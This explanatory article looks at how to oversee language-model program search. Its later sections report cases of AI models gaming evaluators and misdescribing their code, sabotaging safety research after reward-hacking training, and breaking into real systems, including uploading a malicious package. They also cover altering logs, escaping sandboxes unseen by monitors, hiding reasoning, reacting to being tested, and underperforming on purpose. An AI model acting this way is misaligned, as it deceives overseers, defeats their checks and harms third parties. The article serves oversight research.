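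Goodhart's law hardly applies when the evaluator checks exactly what the user wants. If exact arithmetic confirms that 26 circles fit in a square, a larger sum of radii is a real improvement, no matter how many programs the search tried.

### Why evolved code grows

Selection by score doesn't favour clear code either. A clear program has no advantage over an obscure one with the same score, and it is at a disadvantage if the obscure one scores slightly higher.

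A version of this problem appeared in genetic programming decades before language models. The evolved programs tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. One explanation is that a random change is less likely to break a program if much of its code does nothing. Another is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a blind search tends to find long ones.

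Language models can recognise and delete useless code, so their programs need not bloat as much. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the seed. Programs for the contest tasks, which started out much longer, did not grow. These runs had only 100 proposals, and longer searches may add more lines. The number of numerical constants in the mathematical programs rose faster than the line count, to 1.70 times the original. Extra constants are worse for a reader than extra lines, because a constant such as the 213 in Google's memory-layout rule does not show why it works.

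The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. Suppose four programs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 lines score 50, 54, 56 and 60. Longer programs do better, so selection favours length. The penalty per line that exactly cancels this advantage is

c = Cov(length, score) / Var(length)

which here is 40/125, or 0.32. The adjusted scores are 46.8, 47.6, 46.4 and 47.2. Length no longer brings any advantage on average, and the 20-line program comes first. A larger penalty would push the population towards shorter programs, at the risk of losing useful code.

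*LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) controls the length of programs written by a language model in two ways. The prompt sets a maximum number of lines, and because models sometimes exceed it, selection considers length as well as performance. The system doesn't count blank lines or comments, so removing comments or using one-letter variable names doesn't make a program count as shorter. The rock-paper-scissors study used Halstead effort for a similar purpose. None of these measures tests whether a person understands the program, and the three-line packing rule c14 would do well on all of them.

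### The case that program search favours simplicity

Georgiev and colleagues argue that searching among programs favours simple structure even when the score doesn't reward it. One of their examples is the search for a graph with 50 vertices, as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-sided cycles. Counting supports their argument. Fifty vertices allow 1,225 possible edges, so there are 2^1,225 graphs. There are fewer than 2^801 programs of up to 100 characters, at eight bits each, so such programs can output fewer than one in 10^127 of these graphs. The best graph is highly symmetrical, so a program this short can produce it, but none can produce most of the mediocre graphs that trap an ordinary search.

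The argument is strong when programs must be short and must build their output directly. FunSearch met both conditions, and its programs for admissible sets revealed a symmetry that people could use. Requiring one program to work at many sizes, as in the permutation search, has a similar effect.

This argument weakens as the length limit rises. A 1,000-line program can store an irregular object number by number, as two of the published programs for the grid problem did. In search mode the argument mostly fails, because a construction that many programs have refined in turn can be far more complicated than any one of them. Even a short program can run an optimiser for 100 seconds and return something with no pattern a person would recognise.

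Simplicity also does not protect against cheating, since skipping the work often takes less code than doing it. A schedule that leaves out 297 of 300 transactions is easy to produce. The cheat that Poudel and colleagues found in their compression search came from leaving out a piece of code, so a length penalty would not have discouraged it.

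## Which findings about the proposing models still apply

Selection can only spread what the proposing model writes, so an overseer also wants to know the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave when it has a choice. Researchers have measured many propensities of current language models, but mostly in agents that carry out a whole task, and seldom in models that supply code to a search.

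### What the search lets the model do

OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve normally use a model whose weights don't change during the search. In each call, the model receives one prompt and returns one edit. It can't open a file, run its code or remember its previous attempt. It can affect the outside world only through the code it returns.

Vesper, the system in which a second agent looks for cheating, uses a coding agent to propose programs. This agent has tools and, in some conditions, a searchable memory of past trials. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, it gets its own copy of the project, including the evaluator's code, and up to an hour to work on it. With gpt-5.2-codex, Vesper used 54,000 to 119,000 tokens per candidate, compared with about 26,500 for OpenEvolve with the same model.

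A few systems also train the proposing model on the evaluator's scores during the search. Bhan and colleagues contrast their OpenEvolve runs with one such system, TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem.

More of the published findings apply to a coding agent than to a model that makes single edits, and even more apply to a model that is trained during the search. Propensity tests usually give an agent files, tools and a flawed task, which is very close to an agent's situation in Vesper. A model that returns a single edit can't look for the expected answers or try one exploit after another within a session. Research on how training changes a model is relevant only when the search updates the weights, as in TTT-Discover, where an exploit that the evaluator accepts can also change the model.

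### Gaming the tests

Gaming of coding tests is the best documented of these propensities, and researchers have also observed it directly in program search. Besides the benchmarks described earlier, developers run their own tests. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they fake one. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

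| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems, warning against gaming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, warning against gaming | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less and responded better to the warning. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 gamed more often with the warning than without it.

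A model can also appear more honest when it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks with planted shortcuts, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. For one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

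A search prompt contains the scores of earlier programs, which makes it obvious that the new code will be scored too. It doesn't usually mention that anyone is studying the model's conduct. So the 34% may be a better guide than the 7% to how Fable 5.2 would act on a similar flaw in a search, but that is a guess. It would be easy to test by adding the line to the prompt in half the runs and comparing the number of cheats.

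peralice also tested Fable 5.2 on an ordinary coding task with a known flaw in its grading, raising the target score to make it hard to reach. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. A model faces similar pressure when a search has run out of honest improvements. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, claiming that they used slightly different numbers from those in the code. In Vesper, agents record a description of each attempt for later agents to consult, so a false description could mislead the rest of the search as well as the overseer.

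The direct evidence comes from searches that went wrong. Oved and colleagues ran three systems with GPT-5 mini on five tasks, and the evaluators for three of those tasks accepted programs that skipped most of the work. Besides the schedule that left out nearly all its transactions, they found a subtler exploit in a task about minimizing the cost of sending data between cloud computing sites. The program delivered all the data, but the simulator calculated the cost from network information that the program itself had submitted. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost. The researchers detected the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one, and by then it had the top score among all the runs of one system.

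In Vesper, the share of the stronger model's candidates that the second agent flagged was about twice as high when agents could search the database of past trials. Searching past trials may make gaming easier by showing agents which ideas have already failed, but two runs per condition are too few to be sure.

Other evidence counts against Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models game evaluators more. GPT-5 mini, a small model, found exploits that took over a search. Mythos Preview gamed evaluators less than the weaker Opus 4.6 did, and Fable 5.2 did so less than Fable 5.1. A more capable model can find more exploits, but its developer may also have trained it harder not to use them.

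None of these percentages can substitute for p, the chance that one proposal games the evaluator. The benchmarks measure what happens when a shortcut exists, and in some of them the shortcut is the only way to succeed, but many evaluators have no flaw that a model can easily find. Developers may also undercount cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

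Even a good warning in the prompt gives limited protection over a long search. Suppose it halves p, the chance that a single proposal cheats, from 0.001 to 0.0005. Over 2,500 independent proposals, the chance of at least one cheat falls from 92% to 71%.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from gamed training

Gaming can have wider effects when it happens during training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information on how to game coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to game the tasks, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and faking agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety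 research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it still learned to game.

A search with fixed weights can't cause this. If AlphaEvolve's population fills with programs that cheat, the proposing model will imitate them while they appear in its prompts, but its next user gets the same model as before. The model could still have such a tendency from its original training.

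The risk is more plausible when the search trains the model, because the evaluator's score then acts as the reward did in Anthropic's experiment. However, Anthropic trained on many coding tasks, whereas a search typically concerns one, and a model that learns a trick specific to circle packing may not generalise from it. On the other hand, a developer's training usually includes material meant to keep the model well behaved, while training on a single evaluator's score includes none unless someone adds it.

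Later work suggests that the rest of the training matters. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of a related fault, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with a task. It found examples in its reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the fault on a separate test.

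None of this work tested a model trained during a program search. Researchers could do this by running a standard set of behavioural tests on such a model before and after the search. Until they do, the simplest precaution is to keep the winning program and discard the trained weights. That would stop any wider change in the model from affecting later uses, but it wouldn't undo the change's effect on programs the model had already written.

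### Reckless pursuit of a task

The same assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

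Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When it was clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the 30% is difficult to interpret.

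Something similar happened at AISI in an exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to complete. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation system by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

These findings carry over poorly to a model that makes single edits. Each Claude incident involved 10 to 34 hours of work, during which the model could build on its own earlier reasoning. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence without that history. A search that uses single edits starts each one with a fresh prompt. But its programs can still cause harm when they run. The candidates that crashed Google DeepMind's test servers needed an evaluator that rewarded the result, but they didn't need tools.

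A coding agent works in conditions much closer to those of the incidents, especially if it has internet access and the search has stopped finding legitimate improvements. Vesper's agents work for at most an hour, and its second agent looks for cheating in the form of attacks on the score. Neither that experiment nor Anthropic's assessment tested whether an agent in a program search would go outside its workspace. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. A request to pack circles gives a model less reason to break into other systems than such an instruction would.

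The incidents suggest that prompts should state the limits on what the model may do. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. OpenEvolve's standard prompt similarly did not mention the code that users had marked as locked. Adding such limits to a prompt takes almost no effort, but network settings and file permissions still have to enforce them.

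### What written reasoning gives away

Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at changing what their reasoning text contained, which is a reason to trust it.

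That reassurance has weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for AISI that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are fading, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

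In another AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

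OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers acknowledge that measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor.

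For program search, this removes a safeguard overseers have hardly used. Someone who works from AlphaEvolve's database of candidates already judges by outputs, but here the output is at least the complete program. An overseer can run the program again, test it and compare it with its parent, whereas a monitor watching an agent sees a series of actions and has to guess where they are leading.

A model's reasoning could still help explain why a suspicious line is there, but the lack of any mention of the line now proves little. Dropping a slice or redefining the length of a list takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model could plan either without writing anything down. The dropped slice may also have been an ordinary mistake, with no plan behind it.

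A coding agent leaves more to monitor, because its session contains reasoning, commands and failed attempts as well as the final program. But the agent also has more chances to mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor of written reasoning on the Claude incidents. It would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter their own activity logs. Those attempts were still visible in the agents' reasoning, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

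If a search trains the model and also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing that reasoning but keep using the exploit. This is an inference from the OpenAI results, since the published studies of written reasoning were not done inside a program search.

Awareness of being tested makes all these evaluations harder to use. In 96% of the runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43% of those audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without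 that information, nobody can correct the measured rates for use in a search.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, for example to seem less dangerous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 systems. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the report, models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence at the end of 2025 that they attempt it spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI also published an exercise that tried ten methods of detecting underperformance in models trained to hold back. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from honest ones.

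Program search offers some protection against a model that holds back, because selection discards weak proposals. Suppose a model holds back at random in nine out of ten proposals, and the search makes 2,500. That leaves about 250 made with full effort. If their quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 250 is on average about 2.8σ above the mean, compared with 3.5σ for the best of 2,500, so the search still gets most of the benefit.

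A model that held back every time would be harder to notice. The score would level off, as it does in any search, and nobody would know that a better program was possible. Beating a published record doesn't rule this out, since the record may be weak. In Sander's circle-packing project, described below, the old record for 102 circles in a square was a total radius of 5.055, lower than the 5.164 on record for 101. Anyone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle in one of the gaps in the 101-circle packing.

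Running the same search with a model from another developer is a better check, because underperformance would stay hidden only if both models held back to the same degree. A coding agent with memory is a greater concern than a model making single edits, since it can look up the best score so far and stay just below it. Training the model during the search works against underperformance, because it rewards higher scores, and a model that occasionally made a full effort would learn to do so more often. Deliberate underperformance is therefore an exception to the rule that more findings apply once a search trains its model. None of the studies of underperformance tested it in a program search.

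Experiments in which models hide flaws in code on request show that models can do this, but give little evidence of how often they would do it unasked during a program search.

### How the model and the prompt change the result

Evidence on performance suggests that a model's behaviour in a search depends heavily on the prompt and the surrounding system, which would make findings about its propensities harder to transfer.

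Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They tested both on finding a function that overlaps as little as possible with a reflected copy of itself. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to make the same progress, so it was still roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper. It beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

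Bhan and colleagues had a similar impression from their grid problem. They began each search with mostly cheap models and added Claude Opus 4.6 later, because the cheap models could design a good basic program but not the refinements that brought it close to the upper limit. They did not run the models in the opposite order, so the difference may be partly because late improvements are harder for any model.

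The system around a model can matter more than the model itself. On the problem of packing 26 circles, with 40 million tokens each, OpenEvolve reached a total radius of 2.541 using gpt-5.2-codex and cost $245, while Vesper reached 2.636 using the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini and cost $42. The comparison comes from Vesper's developers and covers two runs on one task, but the gap is large. Using the stronger model in Vesper improved its best score by only about 0.00001. The second agent flagged none of the weaker model's candidates, so a user worried about gaming might reasonably start with a weaker model on an easy problem, though this doesn't guarantee there will be no gaming, since GPT-5 mini also produced exploits.

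People influence the result through the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice almost always led to significantly better results. The system exploited each piece of advice as far as it could while keeping to the general idea. Merely stating what size of Nikodym set was achievable helped immediately. In another experiment, they supplied hints from a published paper, and after a few hundred rounds AlphaEvolve reproduced the paper's complicated construction in code and slightly improved on it for small primes.

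A false hint could do harm. If a user said a score was achievable when it wasn't, the model would face an impossible task, and Mythos Preview gamed such tasks 37.5% of the time. Georgiev and colleagues did not test false hints. An overseer investigating a suspicious program should also check the prompt, which turned out to explain the strange comments in the Gemini classifiers.

Simpler loops can do about as well as elaborate ones. In experiments by Oved and colleagues, the advantage of evolution over independent sampling was mostly small. Each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as a program written from the task description alone. In a smaller repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5, the size of the advantage also depended on the task.

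Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, went further and dropped the population. A script of about 400 lines shows Claude Fable 5.1 the current best program, a table of scores and the last 12 ideas, and keeps the model's replacement only if it scores higher. In one night and for $27.72, the project beat the published records for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114, by 2.4% to 5.4%. The starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model proposed anything, so the result is weaker evidence for the loop than it seems. Fourteen further rounds, one of which produced no program, raised the total score across all the test cases by about 1%, with nearly all of the gain in the first five rounds.

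A person overseeing a loop like Sander's could read every proposal, since it produced only thirteen, each with a short description of its idea. Having fewer proposals also makes a rare cheat less likely to appear. If each proposal has a probability of 0.001 of being a cheat, the chance of at least one is 1.3% in thirteen proposals, compared with 92% in 2,500.

| Finding about language models | Where it carries over | Strength of the evidence |
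|---|---|---|
| They game coding tests | All searches with a flawed evaluator; probably most for agents that can read its code | Strong that it happens, from direct observation; weak on how often |
| More capable models game more | Unclear | Weak: one direct test on one task, with contrary results elsewhere |
| Training on gamed tasks leads to wider misbehaviour | Searches that train the model; a fixed model can only bring it from earlier training | Good outside program search; inference within it |
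| They pursue a task recklessly | Coding agents, especially with internet access; little for single edits | Good outside program search; inference within it |
| Their written reasoning gives less away | Any search whose overseer relies on that reasoning | Good outside program search; inference within it |
| They behave differently when they think they are being tested | Probably all searches, in an unknown direction | Early results outside program search; inference within it |
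| They can underperform on request | Mainly a model that holds back every time; less if the search trains it | Good that they can, no sign by late 2025 that they do so unprompted; inference within a search |
| Results depend on the model, the prompt and the surrounding system | All searches | Direct, but from a few tasks |
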